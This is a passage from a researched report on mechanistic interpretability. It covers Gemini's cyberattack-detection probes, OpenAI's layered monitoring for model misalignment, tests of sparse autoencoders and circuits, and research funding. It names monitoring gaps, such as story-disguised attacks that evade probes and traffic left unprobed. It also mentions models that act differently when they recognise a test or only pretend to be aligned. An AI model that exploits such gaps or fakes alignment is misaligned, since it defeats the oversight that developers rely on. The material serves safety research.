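Google DeepMind provides the best evidence of use in a product. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the work behind probes that now run on public versions of Gemini. The researchers wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to distinguish from legitimate questions from programmers and security staff.

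The obvious alternative is to have a second language model read every request, which could double the cost of running the service if that model is about as capable as the first. A probe costs almost nothing in comparison, because it only adds a small calculation on activations that Gemini already computes to answer the user. Kramár and colleagues put its cost at less than a ten-thousandth of that of a language model monitor.

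The simplest kind of probe, however, failed badly on long prompts, and Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens. This probe gives each token a score and averages the scores, so a lot of harmless text can lower the average enough to hide a short harmful request. For example, if ten harmful tokens score 4 each, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above zero, it catches the request in a 20-token prompt, where the average is 1.5, but misses it in a 1,000-token prompt, where the average is −0.95.

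One solution is to average the scores over short stretches of text and use the highest result. In the example, the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens averages 4 however long the prompt is. But a longer prompt also contains more harmless stretches that might score highly by accident, which can cause many false alarms. The researchers' preferred probe uses a version of this method that also learns how much weight to give each token within a stretch.

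| Monitor | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple probe, average score | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Simple probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Preferred probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a second model | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The overall error covers nine sets of prompts and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Almost all users are harmless, so even a low rate of false alarms would affect many people.

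The preferred probe comes close to Gemini 2.5 Flash by this measure, but it is weaker against determined attackers. It missed 42% of the attacks that another model had disguised as stories, compared with 21% for Flash, and 26% of attacks that developed gradually over a conversation, compared with 14%. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

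When the two monitors are combined, the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to Flash. With about 8% of requests passed on, the combination made fewer errors than either monitor alone. It could also beat Flash at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost, although the margins of error were wide and overlapped for most of the settings the researchers compared.

This is much stronger evidence of usefulness than a demonstration, since the company compared the method with the alternative it would otherwise have paid for. It is weaker evidence for mechanistic interpretability, because the probe learned from labelled examples of attacks and harmless requests, and building it didn't require understanding how Gemini represents a cyberattack. But the people who built it included researchers from the field, among them Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy, who had led the early conference papers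 on modular addition and automated circuit discovery.

### Monitoring inside OpenAI

OpenAI uses probes to watch for misbehaviour by its models rather than by their users. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes activation probes as the first layer of OpenAI's internal monitoring, followed by an AI reviewer and two further stages of investigation. OpenAI set the probes to catch as much misbehaviour as possible, accepting some false alarms, and sends a random 5% of the activity they don't flag for further review, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised*.

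But OpenAI does not use the probes on reinforcement learning runs for its most advanced models or on its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. These go directly to the AI reviewer, which examines an agent's conversations, written reasoning and use of tools. OpenAI therefore relies on what the model writes and does for some of the work in which a misbehaving model could do the most damage.

OpenAI shows the same preference when it judges whether its models are aligned. *How we measure alignment* describes three approaches: fixed tests, observation of models during training and real work, and AI auditors that try to provoke bad behaviour. All three study behaviour, even though OpenAI acknowledges that models may act differently when they recognise a test. In its experiment on Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic dealt with this problem by changing the model's activations.

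### Start-ups and their claims

Start-ups have also formed around the subfield. According to Astral Codex Ten, tens of millions of dollars went into it after the first SAE results of 2023. The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues lists six authors affiliated with Martian, a start-up, so small companies as well as large ones now employ interpretability researchers. This funding and hiring show that investors expect results from the research, but not that any customer has solved a problem with it.

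The start-up Goodfire has made some of the boldest claims. Its *Intentional design* sets out a plan to control what models learn during training. Goodfire compares the advance over present methods to the difference between selective breeding and genetic engineering. It expects the approach to let a model learn from written feedback with few examples, and to help keep the training process aligned. These are goals for a future product, and Goodfire has a commercial incentive to describe them optimistically.

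Nick Cammarata of Goodfire offers more evidence for the science behind the plan. He says most neurons in large models have one main function. If he is right, developers could see more directly what training has changed. Cammarata, quoted by thezvi, estimates that most of the other neurons in Qwen3-32B have two related functions, and that only 2% to 4% of the total remain unexplained. Goodfire says it found similar results in models with trillions of weights.

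*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether interpretable neurons are useful in practice. Both researchers were at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme. They selected neurons in open models based on what activates them and how they affect the output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with the neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models given extra training.

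These results come from outside Goodfire and support the idea that single neurons are more useful than researchers had thought, but they don't test Goodfire's own methods for shaping a model during training. On this evidence, Goodfire belongs among the companies that publish demonstrations, although it plans to go much further. The detection results also suggest that a business with plenty of labelled examples of the text it wants to block would probably do better with an ordinary classifier, which is simpler. Neurons could help a business that has no examples yet.

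### Did companies follow the conferences?

Whether use in industry came before or after academic recognition depends on the level of adoption.

| Date | Step | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Anthropic begins publishing its research on transformer circuits | Company research |
| Spring 2023 | ICLR includes the first papers presented as mechanistic interpretability | Conference |
| May 2024 | Anthropic releases the Golden Gate version of Claude | Company demonstration |
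| July 2024 | ICML hosts the first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop | Conference |
| June 2025 | OpenAI publishes its work on persona features | Company demonstration |
| September 2025 | Anthropic reports white-box tests of Sonnet 4.5 | Pre-release check |
| January 2026 | Google DeepMind describes the probes it runs on Gemini | Use in a product |
| October 2026 | OpenAI describes the probes in its internal monitoring | Internal monitoring |

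Company research came before conference recognition. Anthropic had been publishing for more than a year when the first papers under the subfield's name appeared at ICLR, and it had scaled SAEs to a commercial model before the first workshop. Companies put the research to practical use later, when the number of main-track papers was already rising fast. Conference reviewers in 2023 and 2024 may have been responding to companies' interest in the field, but they could not have been responding to the tests of Sonnet 4.5 or the Gemini probes described in 2026.

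It is equally hard to argue that conference acceptance persuaded companies to use the methods. Anthropic developed its own tools and published most of them on its website. The practical reasons companies give are cost, suspicious test results, and models whose reasoning is less visible, which have little to do with peer review. Conferences probably helped more by training people the companies could hire.

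However, practical success has changed the direction of research. Google DeepMind's team used the Sonnet 4.5 audit, a rival company's release check, as its opening example when explaining its move away from ambitious reverse engineering. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda, who leads the team, also named the audit as one of the cases that had influenced the decision.

The methods AI companies use only partly match those most common at the conferences. SAEs, the subject of many papers, are used in OpenAI's experiments and Anthropic's audits. The methods that run continuously on real traffic are probes, which machine learning researchers were already using in 2016. These applications make little use of circuits, the subject of much of the early conference work.

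The difference makes sense given what each job requires. To train a probe, a company has to know what it is looking for and have examples of it. Google DeepMind had security experts who could supply examples of cyberattacks. Once trained, the probe can check millions of requests with little compute. Before a release, auditors have fewer cases to examine and more time for each, but they don't always know what might be wrong. They can use an SAE or a natural language autoencoder to find possibilities they had not thought of, and they have time to investigate a few false leads. Google DeepMind has nevertheless given SAEs a lower priority, and the case for using them in audits depends on whether they find problems that methods requiring fewer resources would miss.

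## Have the recognised results survived later tests?

Most of the recognised experiments have held up, but some of the hopes based on them have not. In 2025, several groups found that SAEs usually did worse than much simpler methods at detecting concepts in a model's activations and at steering its answers. Others showed that the usual scores for SAEs and circuits depend heavily on how researchers run the test. Later work has softened some of these findings. The 2022 toy model of superposition has grown in standing and is now the basis of a prize-winning explanation of why larger language models perform better. Critical papers typically appeared about a year after the work they tested, and the same conferences accepted most of them.

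### Detecting harmful requests

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so researchers cannot check directly whether an SAE has found them. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing SAEs instead on a practical task where a good SAE ought to help: detecting prompts in which a user asks for something harmful. Some of the prompts included a jailbreak, which is text meant to get round a model's safety training.

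An ordinary linear probe draws on all of a layer's activations, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. A probe that uses only a few SAE features has less opportunity to do this, so the team had reason to think it might cope better with unfamiliar prompts. They trained both kinds on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including jailbreaks they had left out of the training data. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding instruction in capital letters.

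The team scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. On the unfamiliar prompts, the linear probe scored 0.999. The best single SAE feature could not separate even the training examples. Probes with about 20 features fitted those examples and did well on similar ones, but lost more accuracy on unfamiliar prompts than the linear probe did. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

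Part of the problem was that the SAEs discarded relevant information. On familiar test prompts, a linear probe trained on an SAE's reconstruction of the activations scored only 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activations. On unfamiliar prompts, it scored 0.048 lower.

The SAEs did help reveal a flaw in the data. One of the best features for telling the two sets of prompts apart responded to question marks, which worked only because the harmless set contained questions and the other did not. The team corrected this and other formatting differences before making the comparison, and the corrections presumably helped the linear probe too. The final scores therefore understate what the SAEs contributed.

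Smith and colleagues also came to doubt their original prediction, because harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts. If it isn't, even a perfect SAE could lose to a linear probe. One reader argued that the experiment showed little about SAEs in particular, because it had tested the general idea that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few understandable concepts. The team agreed that one failure proved little, but they gave basic SAE research a lower priority because other groups were getting similar results and few people had found a task on which SAEs clearly beat a good baseline.

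### A hundred and thirteen more datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest of those other results. Two of its five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on the Google DeepMind experiments. The group collected 113 datasets, on subjects as different as front-page headlines and the emotions in tweets, and tested whether adding SAEs to five standard probing methods would bring any benefit.

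For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on one set of examples and recorded its score on another. They then did this again with SAE probes added to the candidates. This avoids the common mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting the best test score, which will sometimes beat the baseline by luck. Luck on the first set is unlikely to carry over to the second.

With plenty of training data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions, so they tried four:

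- very little training data, down to two examples
- unbalanced data, in which as few as 5% of examples belonged to one class
- wrong labels, on up to half of the training examples
- test examples of a different kind, for instance in another language

Sparse autoencoders brought no meaningful average improvement in any of the settings tested. They did better on some individual datasets, but nobody could have known in advance which ones.

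*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a forum post about the project, reports that SAEs repeatedly looked promising at first, but their advantage disappeared once the researchers worked harder on the baseline. The result is more credible because the researchers had wanted SAEs to outperform the baselines. The post also adds to the doubts about reconstruction error as a guide to practical usefulness.

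The project also weakened the case for using SAEs to find flaws in data. Kantamneni and colleagues got similar insights from an ordinary probe by looking at the texts that activated it most. But a probe needs labelled examples, so the comparison is fair for cleaning a labelled dataset and less fair for an open-ended search, such as OpenAI's search for the features behind emergent misalignment.

### Steering, and the trouble with labels

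The Golden Gate version of Claude had made steering famous. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with other ways of steering a model to bring a chosen concept into its answers. For each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models, they sampled 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope features. This should have favoured SAEs, since every concept came with a feature that supposedly represented it.

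A language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is zero if any grade is zero. An answer about the Golden Gate Bridge that ignores the question therefore scores zero, however fluent it is. Grades of 2, 1 and 1 give an overall score of 3 / (1/2 + 1/1 + 1/1) = 1.2.

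The table also includes results for detecting whether a text contains a concept. Difference in means, one of the simplest methods, averages a model's activations on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. LoRA retrains a model by adding a small number of weights. ReFT-r1 is a method that Wu and colleagues introduced.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
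|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting the model in plain words steered it best. Nearly every method that altered activations steered badly, including the linear probe, which did worse than sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The paper's subtitle, *Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders*, is accurate for prompting and difference in means, but SAEs were not unusually poor among methods that alter activations.

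The detection scores depended heavily on how the feature was chosen. When the researchers chose it using labelled examples instead of its published label, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 with the same SAEs, about the same as a classifier that only counts words (0.914). Wu and colleagues acknowledged that automatic labels tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract ideas, and that this explained at least part of the poor result. However, choosing features that were better at detection did not improve steering.

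A year later, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) published *Steering LLMs?*, which they call a partial rebuttal. They labelled Gemma Scope features with the tags that people had attached to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. A feature that was active on most posts tagged "baseball" and few others got that label. They kept only the best matches and chose a steering strength for each. On several of the websites' topics, the features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still less well than prompting did. On the grade for including the concept, SAEs scored nearly as high as prompting. The method also worked on a layer that the researchers had not used to tune it.

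This is good evidence that some SAE features control what their labels describe. It is weaker evidence that SAEs can compete with LoRA, because the LoRA scores came from AxBench's original concepts. The new concepts were probably easier, since scores for prompting rose as well. Keeping only the best matches also means that someone who wants to steer a model towards a particular concept may find no suitable feature. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as a controlled form of damage to the model and see more use for it in research than in products.

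### Scores that random networks can match

The experiments on probing and steering compared SAEs with rival methods, while other tests examined the scores that had made SAEs look successful. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A randomised network has learned nothing, so a score that measures learned features should be much lower for it.

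The researchers sampled 100 features from each sparse autoencoder (SAE), had a language model describe them, and tested whether a language model could use the descriptions to recognise the words on which each feature was active. The scores for random and trained models were often similar, especially in the larger models. Scores fell to about chance only in a separate control that kept the trained weights but gave every occurrence of a word a new random representation.

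That last result suggests an explanation. Even a random network usually produces similar activations for two occurrences of the same word. An SAE can therefore find a feature for the word "serendipitous", and a language model can describe that feature perfectly, even though the network has not learned what the word means.

Heap and colleagues did find that the SAEs captured an effect of training that the standard average score had missed. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. In the random models, features responded to only one or a few words in every layer.

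The finding casts less doubt on the earliest SAE papers than on later ones that used the same kind of score for much larger models. Small random models scored relatively poorly, and one of the two models that Cunningham and colleagues studied was the small Pythia-70M. Anthropic had run a similar check on its one-layer model in 2023 and found that the score did distinguish the trained model from a random one.

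Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a more direct test. They trained four designs of SAE on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features present at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three found only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common.

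TopK, the fourth design, found 43% of the features. When every feature was equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK found three of the 3,200. The results therefore depend heavily on the design, and a good reconstruction is almost no help in telling which design has worked.

The researchers then used real activations, mainly from Gemma 2 2B, to compare normal SAEs with versions in which they had restricted some weights to random or nearly random values.

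| Test | Normal SAE | Restricted SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact about a subject | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These gaps are strikingly small, but the restricted version that matched normal SAEs on interpretability is less random than it sounds. Training could move each feature's direction as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). A direction can meet that condition and still have a similarity of 0.6 with some quite different feature. Two random directions in a layer of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the restricted SAE could still learn a good deal. The experiment supports Korznikov and colleagues' main conclusion that a good score cannot validate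 an SAE's features, but it does not show that normal SAEs learn nothing.

### The circuit that scored 87%

Circuits had a similar problem earlier. The best-known circuit, for choosing between two names in GPT-2 small, had a faithfulness of 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders repeated the test with small changes in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024). Some versions gave scores above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. Others gave scores below zero, meaning that it favoured the wrong name.

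Few readers would notice the changes. Wang and colleagues had knocked out whole attention heads, and Miller and colleagues also tried knocking out individual connections. They replaced activations with values from a single comparison sentence instead of an average over several, or made the replacement at every word instead of only at certain positions. Knocking out connections at specific positions probably best matches what Wang and colleagues believed about the circuit, and it gave a typical score well over 100%. Miller and colleagues also compared the procedures in seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same.

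The circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 1 point on one sentence and 5 on another, while the circuit does so by 2 and 4. Averaging the points first gives 3 out of 3, or 100%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 200% and 80%, which average 140%. Wang and colleagues had averaged first, and the other order gave substantially higher scores. Scores for individual sentences also varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

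Miller and colleagues argued that what the circuit has to explain depends partly on how researchers knock out components. They did not conclude that the circuit was wrong. If researchers replace activations with zeros, the circuit must include the parts that lead the model to predict a name next. If they use averages from similar sentences, the information that a name comes next is preserved, and the circuit only has to explain which name the model picks. Both questions are reasonable, but a score for one can't be used to answer the other.

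One reanalysis made an accepted result look better. Conmy and colleagues had tested ACDC, their algorithm for finding circuits, on tiny transformers built from known programs, and it had not recovered the correct connections perfectly. Miller and colleagues noticed that the connections counted as correct were based on replacing values with zeros, whereas ACDC replaced them with values from other inputs. When they corrected the reference set to match, ACDC recovered it perfectly on both programs they tried. So did two rival algorithms, after the researchers adapted them to test connections as ACDC does.

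### A result that lasted

The toy model in *Toy Models of Superposition* has held up better than either, although the paper never went through conference review. Three years later, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) used a slightly modified version of the model to study why language models improve predictably as they grow. NeurIPS gave the 2025 paper an oral presentation and named it a best paper runner-up, one of seven papers honoured that year (NeurIPS, 2025).

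As language models grow, their loss falls along a smooth, predictable curve called a neural scaling law. To help explain this, Liu and colleagues asked how much of the fall could come from a model's width, meaning the number of dimensions in its activations.

Their toy network compresses a long list of features into *m* dimensions and tries to recover the list. The researchers could make superposition weaker or stronger by changing how training treats the size of the weights. When superposition is weak, the network represents the most common features cleanly and ignores the rest. Its loss then depends on how common the ignored features are, so different kinds of data give different curves.

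When superposition is strong, the network represents every feature, and the errors come from overlaps between them. If only feature B is present, the reading for A is wrong by an amount that depends on how far the two arrows overlap, and the loss counts the square of that amount. The overlaps cannot all be small. For *v* arrows of length one in *m* dimensions, the largest overlap must be at least

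√((*v* − *m*) / (*m*(*v* − 1)))

For three arrows in two dimensions, the formula gives √(1/4), or 0.5, which is the size of the overlap between arrows A, B and C in the first example of superposition above. When the arrows greatly outnumber the dimensions, the result is very close to √(1/*m*). The squared overlap is then about 1/*m*, so doubling the width should halve the loss. In the toy network, this held for many kinds of data and failed only when a few features were far more common than the rest.

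The researchers then examined four families of real language models with between about 100 million and 70 billion weights. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and found that the average squared overlap between tokens did shrink roughly as 1/*m*. They also fitted the models' losses to this formula:

loss = *C* / *m*ᵃ + a constant

The constant covers error that extra width cannot remove, such as the uncertainty in language itself. The theory predicts that the exponent *a* is 1, and the measured value was 0.91 ± 0.04. A separate calculation from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla scaling experiments gave 0.88 ± 0.06. With an exponent of 0.91, doubling the width removes about 47% of the loss that depends on width, compared with the predicted 50%.

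That is a close match for such a simple theory, although both values are about two margins of error below 1. It doesn't prove that overlaps cause the whole effect, because wider models usually have more layers too, and Liu and colleagues could not separate the two contributions. They also mention another toy model that predicts the same relationship for a different reason. And because their features are tokens, the result does not settle whether the more abstract features that SAEs are meant to find are also in superposition. Still, the model tested here gave a nearly correct numerical prediction about real networks, even though its creators were unsure it would apply to them.

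### Appealing examples and useful tools

Stephen Casper, who had accused the forum community of reinventing older methods, also argued that researchers won attention with appealing examples of features and circuits, and too rarely showed that their tools could do a useful job better than existing ones.

Casper worried that this also misled people outside the field. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had told policymakers that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem of AI. Casper accepted that Olah and colleagues carefully described how much work remained, but thought confident headlines about interpretable features had contributed to the misunderstanding. Some readers replied that the firm was responsible for its own false statement and that Anthropic had never claimed to have solved the problem.

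The order of events largely supports Casper's criticism in the case of SAEs. Researchers had scaled them to Claude and GPT-4 by June 2024, but the broad comparisons with strong baselines on practical tasks came only in 2025. The criticism applies less to the paper on modular addition, which set out to explain how a network worked and did so in unusual detail.

Moshkovitz and colleagues make a similar complaint about explainability in general, where only about 11% of the papers they audited formally defined their aim. In response to the objection that deep learning also ran far ahead of its theory and still succeeded, they argue that its improving predictions were a clear sign of progress and that explainability has no equivalent. Tests such as AxBench are an attempt to provide one, though only for research that promises a practical benefit.

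### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Since Google DeepMind's team announced its change of direction in late 2025, much of the argument has been about what the field should aim for. Supporters of pragmatic interpretability choose a safety problem with a measurable outcome and use whatever method works best, while supporters of ambitious interpretability want a complete account of how a model works. Barez and colleagues list these as two of six orientations in current research, and Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed the programme of the 2026 ICML workshop to encourage debate between the two sides.

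The pragmatic case rests partly on the negative results. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues doubted that a model necessarily contains one true set of concepts for researchers to find. They also argued that an approximate understanding may be enough for important jobs, such as finding out whether a model is only pretending to be aligned. A method that will eventually help with such jobs should already make something new possible. Researchers can check this now, but they have no agreed way to tell how close they are to a complete explanation.

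This approach depends on choosing the right tasks, which the team admitted was harder than it had expected. A method may fail because the task doesn't suit it, or succeed because the task is easy. Explaining a process is also different from detecting its results. A doctor can understand how a disease works and still use a cheap blood test to diagnose it, so the success of linear probes is not in itself evidence against a more detailed explanation.

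The case for ambitious interpretability is strongest for dangers that nobody has anticipated, such as a new form of deception, because no company has examples of them to train a probe on. Ruling out such behaviour, as Amodei hopes to do, would require a nearly complete account of the model, because the deception could be in any part left out. Current methods are far from this. SAEs fail to reproduce a substantial share of a large model's activations, and the circuit for choosing between two names covers one narrow skill in a small model from 2019.

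The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether modest tools will lead to deeper understanding, and whether there is time to wait for it. Neither disputes the 2025 results. People who favour the ambitious approach can accept that SAEs have failed as classifiers and conclude that the field needs a better way to break a model into parts.

### How long did the corrections take?

The delays below run from the conference where researchers presented a result to the first release of a later test.

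| Accepted result | Conference | Later test | Delay | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit for choosing between names | ICLR, May 2023 | Miller and colleagues, July 2024 | 14 months | The 87% score depends on the procedure |
| ACDC | NeurIPS, December 2023 | Miller and colleagues, July 2024 | 7 months | The algorithm did better than first reported |
| SAEs on Pythia models | ICLR, May 2024 | Wu and colleagues, January 2025 | 8 months | SAEs lost to simpler methods on practical tasks |
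| AxBench | ICML, July 2025 | Jørgensen and Hansen, May 2026 | 10 months | Better labels greatly improved SAE steering |

Many people read these papers online long before the conferences. The SAE paper was posted in September 2023, 16 months before AxBench.

None of these tests refuted an accepted paper outright. Wang and colleagues did get 87% with the procedure they described, and Cunningham and colleagues did find that SAE features were easier to interpret than the alternatives they tried. Neither paper had compared its method with every method a practical user might choose, and reviewers had not required this. Acceptance therefore did not show that SAEs were the best available tool, because nobody had yet made that comparison.

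The conferences also published unfavourable results. ICML accepted both AxBench and the probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues in 2025. In 2026, ICLR accepted *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, and ICML accepted *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Miller and colleagues presented their work elsewhere, at the Conference on Language Modeling. Several of the critics worked in the field themselves. Nanda contributed to the probing study, Atticus Geiger, an organiser of the first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, co-wrote AxBench, and Arthur Conmy, who had led the ACDC paper, worked on the Google DeepMind experiments.

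However, these corrections sometimes reached conferences late or not at all. Heap and colleagues released their paper in January 2025, but it did not appear at ICLR until more than a year later. Google DeepMind's results, from one of the most influential tests of SAEs, never went through review because the team did not think they would make a suitable paper.

Acceptance is therefore a reasonable sign that an experiment deserves other researchers' attention, but it is weak evidence that the method will beat a strong alternative the paper did not test. The same caution applies to papers that criticise these methods. ICML accepted AxBench just as ICLR had accepted the early SAE papers, and within a year part of AxBench's case against SAEs turned out to depend on the quality of the labels.

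## Could money, prestige or fashion explain the rise?

Money, prestige and fashion probably each explain part of the rise. Growth in language-model research could account for a little under half of the additional papers on mechanistic interpretability. Safety grants, training programmes and Anthropic's reputation drew people into the subject, and some of the new papers are probably older kinds of research under a new name. But favouritism by conference reviewers is unlikely to have produced most of the growth.

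### The boom in language models

If mechanistic interpretability had grown only because of the boom in language models, the two should have grown at about the same rate. Khanbayov and Kurban counted the papers with a keyword containing "language model", which allows a comparison.

| | 2023 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All main-track papers | 12,121 | 19,800 | 1.6-fold |
| Papers with a language-model keyword | 944 | 3,720 | 3.9-fold |
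| Papers on mechanistic interpretability | 13 | 100 | 7.7-fold |
| Mechanistic papers per 1,000 language-model papers | 14 | 27 | 2.0-fold |

If the number of papers had grown at the language-model rate, it would have risen from 13 to about 51. That growth would account for 38 of the 87 additional papers, or 44%, and leave 49 to be explained by other factors.

This calculation starts from only 13 papers, so by chance alone the underlying growth could plausibly be anywhere from about fourfold to 14-fold. The low end is hardly more than the growth of language-model papers. The keyword method also missed papers. If it missed 12 in 2023 and none in 2025, the true growth would be fourfold, leaving almost nothing to explain. Missing 12 is plausible, since the audit by Moshkovitz and colleagues implied 23 mechanistic papers in 2023 at ICML and NeurIPS alone. But the method presumably missed papers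 in 2025 too, which would raise the growth estimate.

The calculation also assumes that interest in explaining language models grows in step with interest in using them. Some related topics grew faster than language models. Over the same two years, papers on scaling laws rose from 10 to 63, and papers on state space models, an alternative to the transformer, rose from 3 to 42. Both come from a list of unusually fast-growing topics, so they aren't typical, but they show that a young topic can outgrow language models without special help from funders or famous laboratories.

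Khanbayov and Kurban think the boom sustains mechanistic interpretability but doesn't include it. They argue that as companies use larger models in medicine and law, people have more reason to ask why a model gave a particular answer. This is plausible, but keyword counts can't test it.

### Grants

If money drove the growth, grants should have come before the papers, and the papers should have followed the grants. The first part fits. In October 2021 Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for research on AI alignment. Chris Olah wrote the section of the call published as *Interpretability* (Bergal and Beckstead, 2021). He asked for research that turns a network's weights into algorithms people can understand, and preferred a rigorous account of a narrow part of a model to a looser account of the whole. He also told applicants that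 studying new features and circuits was comparatively low-risk, since they could reliably find something interesting.

One of the founders of the approach therefore helped to define what a major funder would pay for, about 18 months before the first papers under the subfield's name appeared at ICLR. Those papers were much like the work the call described, explaining a narrow behaviour in detail. The resemblance doesn't show that the call shaped the papers, because Olah's articles had already set the example.

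The call led to $16.6 million in grants in April 2022, spread over several research directions. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists 24 recipients, six of them for interpretability, but doesn't give a total for the six. Those six include David Bau, a co-author of the ROME paper on editing facts, and Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP. The money therefore went to established academics, including one from the older NLP community, as well as to newcomers from the forums.

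Other grants were for interpretability alone. Open Philanthropy recommended $2.6 million over four years for Nora Belrose's research at EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and $1 million over two years for a Harvard group led by Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas. Bau's group received a further $1.1 million, according to Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University Large Language Model Interpretability Research (2024)*. Open Philanthropy's *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group Interpretability Work* describes a grant of $737,000 to a group led by Atticus Geiger, partly to write free course materials on mechanistic interpretability and run a mentorship programme. These four grants total about $5.5 million.

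The yearly totals fit the money explanation less well. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, a 2024 forum post, sorted the funder's grants by subject. The table shows the post's totals for technical safety research, excluding evaluations of what models can do, alongside Khanbayov and Kurban's paper counts.

| Year | Technical safety grants, excluding evaluations | Main-track papers on mechanistic interpretability |
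|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $62.1 million | – |
| 2023 | $43.4 million | 13 |
| 2024 | $10.8 million (projected) | 27 |
| 2025 | – | 100 |

Funding fell while the number of papers rose. However, the 2024 funding figure is too low because the funder had not yet published all of that year's grants, and the totals cover all technical safety research, not only interpretability. A grant also pays for several years of work, so money from 2022 could easily have supported papers that appeared in 2025. The figures therefore rule out only the simplest version of the explanation, in which the number of papers each year depends on that year's grants.

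Funding announced from 2025 onwards came too late to matter. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy announced roughly $40 million for technical safety. Seven of the 21 research areas listed in *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* came under model transparency, including activation monitoring and benchmarks for interpretability. But applicants had until 15 April to express interest, only a month before the year's last submission deadline among the five conferences. Schmidt Sciences has since joined as a funder, and *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* offers $300,000 to $1 million per project for ways to detect and reduce deceptive behaviour in models. Interpretability was by then well established at conferences, so recognition may have attracted funding as well as resulting from it.

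Grants are probably the smaller part of the money, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay their own interpretability researchers and buy the computing they need. A better test would be to count how many accepted papers thank a safety funder or have an author at one of these companies, and to compare acceptance rates for papers with and without these ties, but nobody seems to have done this.

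### Training programmes

Funders also paid to train people. The best-known programme is MATS (originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a fellowship that pairs people entering AI safety with experienced researchers for about three months. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support* (2024) records $2.4 million in funding for two rounds of the fellowship, and Good Ventures' *MATS Research* (2025) records another $2.3 million so that one cohort could continue its projects.

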